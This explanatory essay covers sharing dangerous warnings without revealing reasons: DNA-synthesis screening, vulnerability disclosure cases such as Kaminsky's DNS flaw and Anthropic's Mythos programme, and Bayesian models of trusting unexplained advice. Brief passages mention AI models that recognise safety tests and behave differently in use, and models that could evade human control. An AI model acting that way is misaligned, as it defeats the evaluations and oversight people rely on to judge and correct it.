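Companies that make DNA to order can use related cryptography to act on a warning without seeing it. They want to refuse orders for dangerous sequences, but a public list of new threats would show an adversary what to make. Customers also want to keep their orders secret.

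*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes a free service, SecureDNA, that protects both secrets. It cuts each order into short pieces and checks them against a database of dangerous ones. Ordinary hash codes wouldn't hide the pieces, because anyone could hash possible pieces until a code matched, much as B's director could hash his forty project names. Adding random characters wouldn't help here, because two copies of the same piece would then have different codes and the system couldn't match them.

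SecureDNA instead combines each piece with a secret key that is divided among several servers. The DNA company disguises the piece before sending it, and the servers apply the key without learning what the piece is. The company then removes the disguise and sends the result to the database, which reports whether there is a match. The servers limit how many pieces anyone can process, which makes guessing impractically slow. In Baum and colleagues' example, an intruder would have to break into three of five servers between key changes.

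When SecureDNA's developers tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders, every sequence it rejected was closely related to a known hazard. They also said that, by design, nobody knows the full list of hazards, because a scientist can add a threat without showing it to the servers or, if the system is set up that way, to other contributors. But *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes a curator who fills the list and knows what is on it.

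Sherman and colleagues found that SecureDNA, like Google's proof, had a weakness outside its cryptography. The database and key servers never verified whom they were communicating with. If a DNA company connected to a corrupted server, an intruder could pose as that company and evade the limits on guessing. Version 1.1.0 fixed this. SecureDNA's team said it also relied on monitoring for unusual behaviour, and that keeping the list secret was not very important because most known hazards are already public. The exceptions are the few newly discovered hazards, whose discoverers most need a way to warn people quietly.

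The system makes joint action easier, since every company that uses it can refuse the same order without knowing why. It doesn't establish that a hidden entry should be there, so somebody still has to examine the reasons for each one. If a scientist adds a harmless sequence by mistake, companies may turn away legitimate customers, and neither they nor the customers will be able to see the error.

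### What a program can't check

SecureDNA's designers first had to turn a biological judgement into a search for exact matches. They listed pieces of each known hazard, along with variants they predicted would work the same way. The search can find anything on that list, but it can't determine whether an unfamiliar sequence would cause a pandemic.

The other methods also depend on a test settled in advance, such as whether Google's circuit adds points correctly or whether OpenSSL sends one user's password to another. Cuéllar and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs exist for every problem in NP, which is roughly the class of problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, however hard it was to find. This class covers much of mathematics and software, but not most warnings about a technology, which are arguments about cause and effect.

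The researcher's warning contains several such arguments. She believes that her method works outside a computer, that a handful of people could carry it out in a few months, that somebody would, and that nobody could stop them in time. She could write a program that simulates all this and prove that the simulation ends in catastrophe. The proof would show only that her model produces that result under her assumptions. To judge whether the model resembles the world, the directors would have to see it, and it contains what she is trying to hide.

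She could still separate out the parts that a program or a measurement can check:

| Part of the argument | Possible method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| She had the method by a certain date | Hash commitment | Whether the method works |
| The method passes a stated test on a computer | Zero-knowledge proof | Whether passing the test means danger in practice |
| A sample matches a known hazard | Physical comparison | Whether the reference sample is genuine |
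| Somebody would use the method, and defences would fail | None | The whole claim |

An AI company could similarly publish a hash of a model, prove that the model with that hash achieved a certain score on a public safety test, and later show that it had released the same model. People would still have to decide whether the test was good, and a model that recognises tests might behave differently in use. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Google's proof covered billions of computing steps, far more than the 1.3 million for Heartbleed, but a large AI model performs many billions of operations to produce a single word.

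Such a proof might also work for the estimate of Claude Opus 4's computation that METR couldn't verify. Anthropic could prove that a public formula gives the stated figure when applied to its private training records. This would rule out arithmetic errors, but METR would still have to trust that the records were complete, just as a weapons inspector has to trust that the reference warhead is genuine.

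A public test can be dangerous too. If the researcher published a program that recognises a working version of her method, an adversary could run his own attempts through it until one passed. Keeping the program secret would prevent this, but outsiders could not then check it for the kind of faults that Trail of Bits found. She would need an examiner to inspect the program on their behalf.

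## Saying what to do now and explaining later

B's director can close the right projects without understanding the researcher's method, as long as he knows which ones they are. Most people are in this position when they install a security update, since they follow an instruction and few ever find out what was wrong. People who favour this approach would send recipients an instruction now and the reasons later, or leave the reasons permanently with the few who need them.

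An instruction usually helps an adversary less than the explanation would. Setting a fixed date for the explanation also makes whoever gives the warning accountable. A software company that receives a warning knows that the details will come out within months, and that everyone will notice if the warning was unfounded. MIRI's donors, by contrast, never learned whether its secret research was dangerous.

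### How coordinated disclosure works

Computer-security researchers argued for years about whether to publish the flaws they found. Some thought that publishing a flaw gave attackers a manual. Others replied that people can protect themselves only from flaws they know about, and that publicity makes companies fix things. As Babbush and Neven describe it, the field settled on compromises that combine disclosure with an embargo, and there is now an international standard. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual form, has five steps:

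1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the software, and says when the details will come out.
2. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many vendors, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University brings the parties together.
3. During the embargo, the vendor writes a patch.
4. The vendor releases the patch and asks users to install it, often with only a brief description of the problem.
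5. The finder publishes the details after users have had time to install the patch, or when the deadline passes, even if there is no patch.

The deadline stops a vendor from keeping a flaw secret forever instead of fixing it, but in practice it needs exceptions. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the rules for flaws the company reports from January 2027. Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if a flaw is serious and 45 if it isn't, or once a patch is out. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days, which may be extended by another seven. If a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator. It normally holds back the full technical details for 30 days after a patch appears, because the patch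 protects only people who have installed it.

Fixes can be slow to reach even users who install updates promptly. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, described a delay that users never see, in which the maker of a shared component can have a fix ready before the manufacturers who build that component into their products pass it on. In response, the team began announcing that a flaw exists without saying what it is. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists the vendor, product and deadline for each new report. For example, it shows that the team reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Manufacturers can prepare for a fix, while attackers learn only that a large piece of software has a flaw, which they would have assumed anyway.

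Embargoes are getting shorter because AI helps attackers find the same flaws and use a patch to work out the flaw it fixes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Project Zero will cut its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Shorter deadlines burden the people who write the patches. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

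### Kaminsky and the internet's address book

Early in 2008, security researcher Dan Kaminsky was looking for a faster way to deliver video when he found a serious flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which converts a web address into the number of the computer that holds the site. An attacker could use the flaw to send a bank's customers to a fake site or to intercept email.

MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) explains how the attack worked. When a DNS server needs an address, it asks another server and accepts a reply only if it carries the right identification number, one of about 65,000. An attacker can send forged replies and try to guess the number before the real reply arrives. This trick was old, and servers had some protection against it because they store each answer for a while before asking again, so the attacker rarely gets a second try. Kaminsky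 had found a way to get as many tries as he liked, and some of his test attacks took only ten seconds.

He needed about 20 seconds to explain this to Paul Vixie, who ran the non-profit organisation behind the most common DNS software. Vixie told him never to repeat it over an unsecured mobile phone. It was an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms.

Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, reconstructed the dates for CERT, which coordinated the response. On 31 March, experts from the US government and the main manufacturers met in secret at Microsoft's campus. Some had boarded planes without knowing what the flaw was. CERT then contacted about 150 vendors in two rounds. The first message asked whether they had written their own DNS software and gave no details. The second explained the flaw and the timetable.

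The group agreed on a stopgap. A patched server sends each question from a randomly chosen port, one of roughly 16,000 numbered channels, and a forged reply has to match the port as well as the identification number. The number of combinations an attacker has to guess among becomes

2¹⁶ × 2¹⁴ = 2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion

The patch also disguised the flaw. Specialists already knew that attackers guessed identification numbers, so making the guess harder didn't reveal how Kaminsky got so many tries. Attackers often study patches for clues, so the vendors released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly for 30 days and promised to explain everything at a conference on 6 August.

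People who ran servers found this hard to accept. They normally weigh the danger of a flaw against the disruption of fixing it, and this patch didn't work properly with some corporate firewalls. Thomas Ptacek, a researcher at Matasano Security, wrote that he doubted "there's really any meat" to the announcement. Dino Dai Zovi, another researcher, thought so much publicity with so little detail suggested a vested interest, and he and others noticed that the timing was perfect for promoting Kaminsky's talk. Kaminsky explained the flaw to both men in a private call, which convinced them. Their support was more persuasive than a friend's would have been, because they had already doubted him in public.

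Halvar Flake, a German researcher, thought silence was more harmful than speculation, because people needed to understand the threat they might face. After reading some basic material, including the German Wikipedia article on DNS, he published a guess on 21 July and invited corrections. A detailed explanation then appeared on the website of Matasano, Ptacek's employer. The firm quickly took it down, but copies had already spread. The secret had lasted 13 days after the patch instead of 29. Working attack code was public two days later, and by 30 July CERT had confirmation that attackers were using the flaw.

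Even without the leak, specialists could tell from the announcement where to look. Dark Reading's *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* reports that another researcher, Pieter de Boer, found the flaw 51 hours after the announcement. His discovery stayed out of the news until Kaminsky's talk, but an attacker might also have found the flaw and told nobody.

Faber measured how quickly people patched their servers. In one group of servers, 62% were vulnerable at the start, and the share fell by about ten points in the first week and eight points a week after that. At that pace, more than two in five were probably still vulnerable when the explanation leaked. About a quarter were still vulnerable after a month, when patching had mostly stopped. Faber concluded that responsible disclosure had worked, that 30 days would have been long enough, and that the earlier months of private preparation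 had added little risk. CERT was judging an effort it had helped to run, but the first confirmed attacks came after the leak, which supports his view that the delay was useful.

### Meltdown and Spectre

A disguised patch isn't always possible. Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the design of computer processors that could let a program read data it shouldn't have access to, such as another program's passwords. Project Zero told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and other researchers found the flaws independently. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, and before then they briefed the largest cloud companies and makers of operating systems. Many smaller cloud companies weren't told, and Intel didn't tell the US government's computer emergency team until the flaws were public.

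The repairs gave the secret away because programmers develop Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, largely in public. To block Meltdown, they had to separate the core of the system more strictly from ordinary programs, which slowed some computers. Outsiders wondered why anyone would rush through such a change over Christmas. An AMD engineer then posted a note explaining why his company's chips didn't need it, which hinted at what was wrong with the others. The press had worked out the outline of the problem by 2 January, and the companies announced the flaws the next day, six days earlier than planned.

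The smaller companies then had to start work when the attackers already knew about the problem. Telling them earlier would have given them time, but by Conjecture's arithmetic it would also have made an earlier leak more likely. Kaminsky's group faced the same choice and told about 150 vendors. This was easier because the vendors could all use one simple fix that didn't expose the problem.

### Passing on a conclusion without its source

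Intelligence services have to warn people who may never learn how the services know. Suppose an informant says that a group plans to attack a railway station next week. The full report describes the informant and how he got the information, but the police need only the target, the date and what to look for. American agencies write those details in a separate passage below a line. They call this passage a tearline because a reader could tear off the lower part of the page and pass it on.

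Deciding what to leave out is difficult. If only three people knew which entrance the attackers would use, naming it could expose the informant, yet it may be the detail the police need most. A vague summary protects him, but the police may then guard every entrance, or none if they have already had several vague warnings that month.

A filter for questions about nuclear weapons works in a similar way. An AI company wants its model to refuse dangerous questions, but much of the knowledge needed to recognise them is secret. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. The agency's specialists gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one about reactors or nuclear medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program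 that sorts conversations into types, without receiving the weapons knowledge behind the list.

This lets the company act on every suspicious question without an official having to explain each one. Its engineers can measure how well the classifier follows the list, but they can't easily tell whether the list leaves something out, because only someone with the classified knowledge can judge that.

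### Early warning of what an AI system can do

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar procedure for AI systems whose abilities could threaten public safety. A developer or outside researcher who discovered such an ability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond, to give them as much time as possible before the public heard.

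They gave two imaginary cases. In one, a developer finds before release that a model is good at breaking into computers, and works with the government to use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, someone makes a freely available biological design tool much more useful for designing pathogens, and the government tracks progress in the field and gradually develops countermeasures. Coordinated disclosure suits the first case better, because the developer still controls the model and defenders can use it to make repairs. In the second case, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, and defences against new pathogens may take years to develop.

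O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged several gaps. Experts hadn't agreed on which abilities were dangerous or how to test for them reliably. Without clear definitions, companies might send the coordinator too many reports to avoid liability, or hold back reports they feared would fall outside legal protection. And no agency clearly had responsibility for some newer risks, such as AI systems that deceive people or act on their own. A coordinator can take a software flaw to a vendor who can fix it, but one who learned that a model could evade human control might have nobody to call except the company that built it.

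### Mythos and the defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic did something close to the first imaginary case. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them, so the company gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software and kept it from everyone else. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the scheme, explains that nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and that other developers would soon have equally capable ones. The partners were supposed to repair their software first.

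Restricting a model to 50 organisations also means trusting their staff and suppliers. Tech Brew (2026) reported that members of a private online group said they had gained access to the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the scheme, and before the US government's cyber-defence agency had it. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for a contractor and that the group had not used the model for attacks.

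Companies outside the scheme also objected that Anthropic required partners to keep their findings confidential, which critics said left smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. The bird-flu board had the same difficulty when it tried to keep dangerous details from the public but not from laboratories that could use them. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic changed the terms so that partners could share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public under the usual disclosure rules. In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to the scheme.

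CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws that the partners found between April and July, based on a survey of some partners. The count doesn't show how many of those flaws have been fixed. The clearest success is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Mozilla owns the code, employs people to repair it and can send the fixes straight to users.

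Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, has done much worse. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12% of all the flaws it had reported. Many of the newer reports had also reached maintainers without an independent check. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had received 45 reports and assessed 34, judging that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

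VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. Its writer, Patrick Garrity, found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number Anthropic claims. He also traced 442 published flaws to the company and found that attackers had exploited two of them. He took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It might also mean that fixing flaws before describing them works. The figures can't show which explanation is right because they don't show what attackers would have done with earlier notice.

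In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) said that something about the data looked "fishy" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic could point to outside tests, including a report from Britain's AI Security Institute that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Those tests support the claim that the model was unusually capable, but Schneier's objection to the unpublished findings stands until the embargoes end and he can check the documents against Anthropic's hash codes.

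### When there is no patch

Explaining later works well for software because someone can usually fix the flaw, users can install the fix easily, and the explanation does little harm once they have. Any of these conditions can fail. Replacing elliptic-curve cryptography, for example, will take years, and Google is aiming for 2029.

If nobody has a specific fix, someone who knows of a danger can still recommend general precautions. Anthropic advised every organisation to install updates faster, require more than a password to log in and keep thorough records of activity on its network. A biologist worried about one virus could campaign for better ventilation and masks, which help against many viruses. Such advice reveals almost nothing because experts already give it. People may ignore it for the same reason, and it may do little about the danger that prompted it.

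The researcher with the cheap route has a harder problem, because her request points to the reason for it. She can partly hide the reason by asking B to close harmless projects too. Suppose two of B's forty projects lead towards the dangerous capability. If she names only those two, B loses no harmless projects, but anyone who sees the list knows exactly where to look. If she names ten, including the two, B closes eight harmless projects, and an adversary who picks one from the list has a 20% chance of choosing a dangerous one. Naming all forty lowers the chance to 5% but shuts down the whole line of work.

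She would do better to find a request with a good public justification of its own, as Kaminsky's group did. Random ports made DNS safer against a known attack, so the vendors could truthfully recommend them without mentioning the new attack. If she made up a reason, B's director might find out and stop believing the other things she says.

A deadline wouldn't help her much either. A vendor hurries because the finder will publish whether or not the patch is ready. The researcher can't credibly threaten to publish her method, since that would cause the harm she wants to prevent, so C's director could let the date pass. She could promise to explain once somebody has built a defence, but that may take decades or never happen. Meanwhile, the directors would be giving up profitable work for reasons they might never see.

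## How far a warning without reasons should change minds

A's director has to estimate, at least roughly, how much the researcher's letter should change his mind. Suppose that before it arrived he saw a 10% chance that the line of work was as dangerous as she fears, and that she puts the chance at 50%. He could stay at 10%, move to 50% or settle somewhere in between.

There is a respectable argument that the director should move a long way toward the researcher's estimate. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. If so, the director doesn't need to see the recipe, because the researcher's 50% already reflects how much it should worry a sensible person.

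### Why honest people should end up agreeing

The argument rests on a theorem that Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people start with the same probabilities, and their revised probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those revised probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's revised probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

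To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the researcher's figure is 50%. Then she would give 50% in every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, so the probability across all those situations together is also 50%. The same reasoning applies to the director's figure. Both figures are the probability of the same event across the same set of situations, so they can't differ.

The assumptions are demanding. Both people must have the same starting probabilities (priors), revise them correctly and assume that the other does too. They must also believe each other. Aumann wrote that two people's figures become common knowledge if they tell each other and trust each other, but a director with a drawer full of similar letters doesn't trust the researcher yet. Aumann also noticed that people who respect each other often go on disagreeing, perhaps because each suspects the other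 of a systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may disregard unpleasant information. The director might disregard bad news about a profitable line of work, and the researcher might disregard signs that her discovery is unimportant.

A probability given without reasons also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's example, two people toss a coin that could be biased to any degree, and each sees only his own tosses. The first person should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 whether he has seen one head in one toss or three heads in four. If the second has seen a single tail, their combined evidence puts the chance at 1/2 in the first case and 4/7 in the second, even though the first person reports 2/3 in both.

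*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two people who share a prior will eventually agree if they keep telling each other their probabilities and revising them, provided there are finitely many things each could have learned. However, the probability they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by showing each other the evidence.

An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* illustrates this with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether they rolled the same number. Whatever they roll, each thinks the chance of a match is 1/6. Because they already agree, exchanging these estimates teaches them nothing, but comparing the dice would answer the question. Two laboratories could be in this position if each held half of a dangerous method and neither half looked alarming by itself.

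Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis regarded such cases as rare. If the dice are slightly uneven, Alice's estimate depends on what she rolled. She might say 17.0% after a six and 16.8% after a five, so Bob could work out her roll. But people can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe that precisely. An exact enough probability could also reveal evidence that someone needs to keep secret. The researcher's "about 50%" is safer to share, but it gives the director less information.

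It also doesn't prove much when two people keep repeating the same figure. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) constructs a conversation in which two perfectly rational people between them say 25% four times in a row, then both jump to 75%. A listener would have thought they had finished before the jump, but each repetition had ruled something out.

### Two warnings, or the same one twice

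Suppose a second person now writes to A's director, also giving no reasons, and also puts the chance at 50%. Everyone started at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Moving to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, takes evidence that multiplies the odds by nine. If the two writers have independent evidence, the director should count both:

1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 90%. But if both writers have seen the same evidence, he should count it only once, which leaves him at 50%. With five writers, independent evidence would take him to 99.98%, while shared evidence would still leave him at 50%. If he saw the reasons, he could tell immediately whether the writers were relying on the same evidence.

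He might split the difference between 50% and 90% and settle on 70%, but that is too high. Suppose each writer ran a test that gives an alarming result 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, and that he thinks it equally likely that they ran separate tests or read the results of the same one. Two alarms come up 18% of the time when there is a single test and 9% of the time when there are two. The writers' agreement therefore makes it more likely that they relied on one test, and the chance of that rises from one half to two thirds. His answer should be

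⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 90% ≈ 63%

If the two writers told each other only their opinions and were as unsure as he is about the overlap, they would also arrive at 63%, even though their pooled evidence supports either 50% or 90%.

The director also needs to know where each writer started. *Updating on the evidence of others*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, examines a rule called upco, which multiplies one person's odds by the other's. For opinions about objective chances, this effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own. The researcher's letter gives 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, so upco would leave the director at 10%. That would be right if she had begun at 50% and learned nothing since, but badly wrong if she began at 10%, as he did. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) describes a similar case, in which two independent experts both say 50% and the person combining their forecasts doesn't know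 where they started. If they started at 10%, the combined forecast should be 90%, and if they started at 90%, it should be 10%.

Many people don't make these corrections. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several experiments on "correlation neglect", the mistake of treating agreement between sources as independent confirmation. Others are more careful when they can see the possible overlap. *Correlation Concern* (2021) reports an experiment by Epstein and Halevy in which most participants did not behave as if they could put a probability on how two things were related. Most of that group leaned towards bets where the relation didn't matter, or at least didn't avoid them. Those careful participants could be little more than a quarter of the total, and the choices were designed to draw their attention to the problem, which a letter from a worried scientist normally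 doesn't do.

Someone who can't find out how much the experts' evidence overlaps can choose a method that does reasonably well even in the worst case. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) surveys this approach, including work by Levy and Razin that sets a limit on how closely the experts' information may be related. A cruder method is for the director to work out what he would do at 50% and at 90%. He needs to investigate the overlap only if the answers differ.

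### What an interested warner can convey

So far we have assumed that the researcher is honest. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled how a listener should interpret advice from someone who wants a somewhat stronger response than the listener would choose if he knew the truth. The adviser can't prove what he says and faces no penalty for saying it, true or not.

Suppose a danger's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The director wants to match his response to the severity, and the researcher always wants him to go 10 points further. If he believed her exact figures, she would add 10 to each. He would learn to subtract 10, she would then add 20, and soon her exact figures would be meaningless.

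She can still credibly tell him something cruder, but in the standard version of the model, the most she can convey is whether the severity is above or below 30. He then responds with the middle of the range she reports, either 15 or 65. When the true severity is 30, she would like a response of 40, which is equally far from both, so she gains nothing by lying about which side of 30 the severity is on. If she wanted him to go 25 points or more beyond the truth, he could learn nothing from what she said.

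Her extra 10 points could come from self-interest or from concern for the public. Taylor's organisation had money and standing at stake, but someone who cares about the public will also want more caution than a firm that bears only part of the damage. In either case, the director should take a plain statement that the danger is serious more literally than a precise estimate of how serious it is.

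When the warner could prove what she knows, however, withholding the evidence normally counts against her. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why in 1981. Suppose ten people have evidence of different strength, scored 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and each wants the director to be as worried as possible. They can hide their evidence but can't fake it. If they all kept quiet, he would assume the average, 55, so everyone at 60 or above would do better by showing their evidence. The average of the rest is 30, so the people at 40 and 50 would then show theirs. This continues until only the person at 10 is silent, and the director can infer that this person has the weakest evidence.

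The reasoning fails if showing the evidence does harm. Suppose the three strongest cases, at 80, 90 and 100, amount to instructions that a responsible person won't release. The people at 60 and 70 still publish, but everyone from 10 to 50 now stays quiet, because the silent group averages 52.5 and silence makes their cases look stronger than they are. The director can no longer treat silence as evidence of a weak case. Because he gives every silent warning the same weight, the three most important get about half the weight they deserve and the weakest gets about five times what it deserves.

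Silence is weaker evidence that a warner has a poor case when more people have evidence too dangerous to share. Suppose a hundred people have evidence with strengths from 10 to 100, with ten people at each multiple of 10, and only one of those at 100 has evidence too dangerous to show. The silent group is then that person and the ten with the weakest evidence. Their average strength is about 18, so silence still counts heavily against a warner. A director should therefore be more patient with unexplained warnings about designing pathogens, where working details are often dangerous, than with those in a field where such details are rarely dangerous.

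Someone who holds a dangerous secret can still safely disclose plenty. The researcher could tell A's director whether she has tested her method, whether anyone competent has checked it for mistakes, and who pays her. Those answers wouldn't help an adversary much. If she withholds them as well, Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning applies in full to that refusal.

### What a warner can offer instead

A record of accurate forecasts is the most natural substitute for reasons. Suppose the director thinks that one in a hundred people who write such letters is a good forecaster, right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that the rest are right half the time. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds that the researcher is a good forecaster by 1.8. She would need eight in a row before he should think it slightly more likely than not that she is one.

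People who warn of catastrophes seldom have eight comparable forecasts to show. If others heed a warning, the disaster may not happen, and then nobody can tell whether the warning was right. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) examines whether a person who sees only experts' forecasts, and never their evidence, can learn to combine them as well as possible "after sufficiently many periods". A scientist who finds one dangerous method in her career doesn't make enough forecasts for others to learn from in this way, as weather forecasters do.

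A warner can back her warning with money by making a bet. If the researcher stakes $2,000 against the director's $6,000 that someone will develop the capability within five years, she breaks even if the chance is 25%. Taking the bet therefore shows that she puts the chance at 25% or more, unless she has something else to gain from persuading him. But a sincere person with poor judgement would take the same bet. If A, B and C stop the work because they believe her, she will probably lose the money. Nobody could collect winnings from a bet on human extinction, although the sceptic could pay first and have the warner repay a larger sum if everyone is still alive on an agreed date. A large bet on an obscure technique would also attract the attention of the adversary she is worried about.

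A demonstration guards against error as well as dishonesty. She could ask the director to set her a problem that only someone with the new capability could solve, then give him the answer without revealing the method. If he chooses the problem, she can't prepare a trick in advance. This would be strong evidence that the method works, but not that a few people with little money could repeat it. It would also prove to everyone who heard about it that the capability is possible, the kind of hint Bostrom worried about. She would do best to arrange it privately, with a harmless problem.

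Public work of similar quality is weaker evidence, though safer to provide. A published record like MIRI's is a fair guide to whether a group deserves funding, but it doesn't do much to show that the group holds a particular secret. Many AI researchers have respectable publications and believe they know something important, and very few of them can have the decisive insight. A donor can reasonably fund a group's private research without making major changes to his life based on its private conclusions.

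The last proposal, from the discussion of Taylor's essay, was to state what share of a forecast rests on hidden reasons. Giving two estimates would be clearer. The researcher might say that she would estimate 20% from the published evidence alone and 50% from everything she knows, so her hidden evidence multiplies the odds by four. The director can check the first figure himself. If he thinks there is an even chance that the hidden evidence is worthless, he can settle on 35%, halfway between the two.

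This also shows him where she started, which was unclear under upco and in the example of the two experts who both said 50%. It doesn't show whether a second warner relies on the same hidden evidence. To establish that, the two warners would have to compare sources privately and tell him only whether the sources overlap. An adversary would learn little from the answer, and in the earlier example it would move the director from 63% to either 50% or 90%. Readers may treat the published part as the whole case and dismiss the warning once they find a flaw in that part.

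### Do people overrate secrets?

In these models, the recipient weighs secret information dispassionately. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) used three experiments on American foreign policy to test whether real people do this or take secrecy itself as a sign of quality.

*how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press account of the research, gives figures for the first two studies. In the first, 97 Americans recruited online played advisers to the State Department and judged four foreign politicians. They read one good thing and one bad thing about each. Some learned that the bad information was secret and the good public, and others the reverse. They then rated on a five-point scale whether the United States should support each politician. The average rating was 2.53 when the bad information was secret and 3.01 when the good information was secret.

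The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995 about whether to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute, the State Department's paper supported intervening and the National Security Council's opposed it. The researchers told 56 students that one of the papers had been classified. Students who thought the Council's paper had been secret rated its quality at 8 out of 11, while those who thought it had always been public rated it at 6.89.

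In the third study, people read a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling jets to Taiwan. Those who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and thought the Council had acted more wisely, according to the researchers' description quoted in Schneier (2013), *Secret Information Is More Trusted*.

These effects are modest, roughly half a point out of five and one point out of eleven, and the groups were small. Preferring secret information is also not obviously irrational. Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that officials may write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read it, and that the author of a secret paper can draw on public sources as well as secret ones. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, a post for intelligence professionals, notes that Travers and colleagues themselves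 accepted that secret information is sometimes better. The mistake is to keep treating secrecy as a sign of quality when readers can judge the text itself.

The participants could read the secret documents in full, but A's director can't read the researcher's reasons, so the experiments bear on his case only indirectly. They suggest that he might overrate a page of ordinary argument if she gave it to him marked "confidential", but they don't show that he would defer to a page he never saw.

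Other research suggests that he might react the other way. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students at Dartmouth College ran experiments on documents meant to discourage belief in a conspiracy theory. The documents worked less well with passages blacked out, because a visible gap can look like a cover-up. By contrast, *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on nationally representative samples and argues that unattributed disclosures by officials can raise support for using force. People may react well to being let in on a secret but badly to seeing someone keep one from them, and the researcher's letter is closer to the second case.

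According to a paper from the National Intelligence University (2023), professionals in American intelligence agencies also strongly prefer classified information to public information, which sometimes makes their work less accurate. An analyst can be badly wrong after giving a report extra weight because it is secret, then counting it several times because the secrecy hides where it came from.

### Iraq's mobile laboratories

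Before the invasion of Iraq, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003 that Iraq had laboratories on trucks and railway wagons for making biological weapons. He cited an eyewitness and said that three other sources supported the eyewitness's account.

The eyewitness was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed on what he said, but would not let American officers question him. The Defense Intelligence Agency still circulated almost a hundred reports based on his account. In 2005 a commission appointed by President Bush and led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that virtually all the intelligence on the laboratories came from Curveball, who had made it up. Another of Powell's four sources was a defector whom the agency had identified as a fabricator nine months before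 the speech. His reports stayed in circulation because nobody had attached that warning to them.

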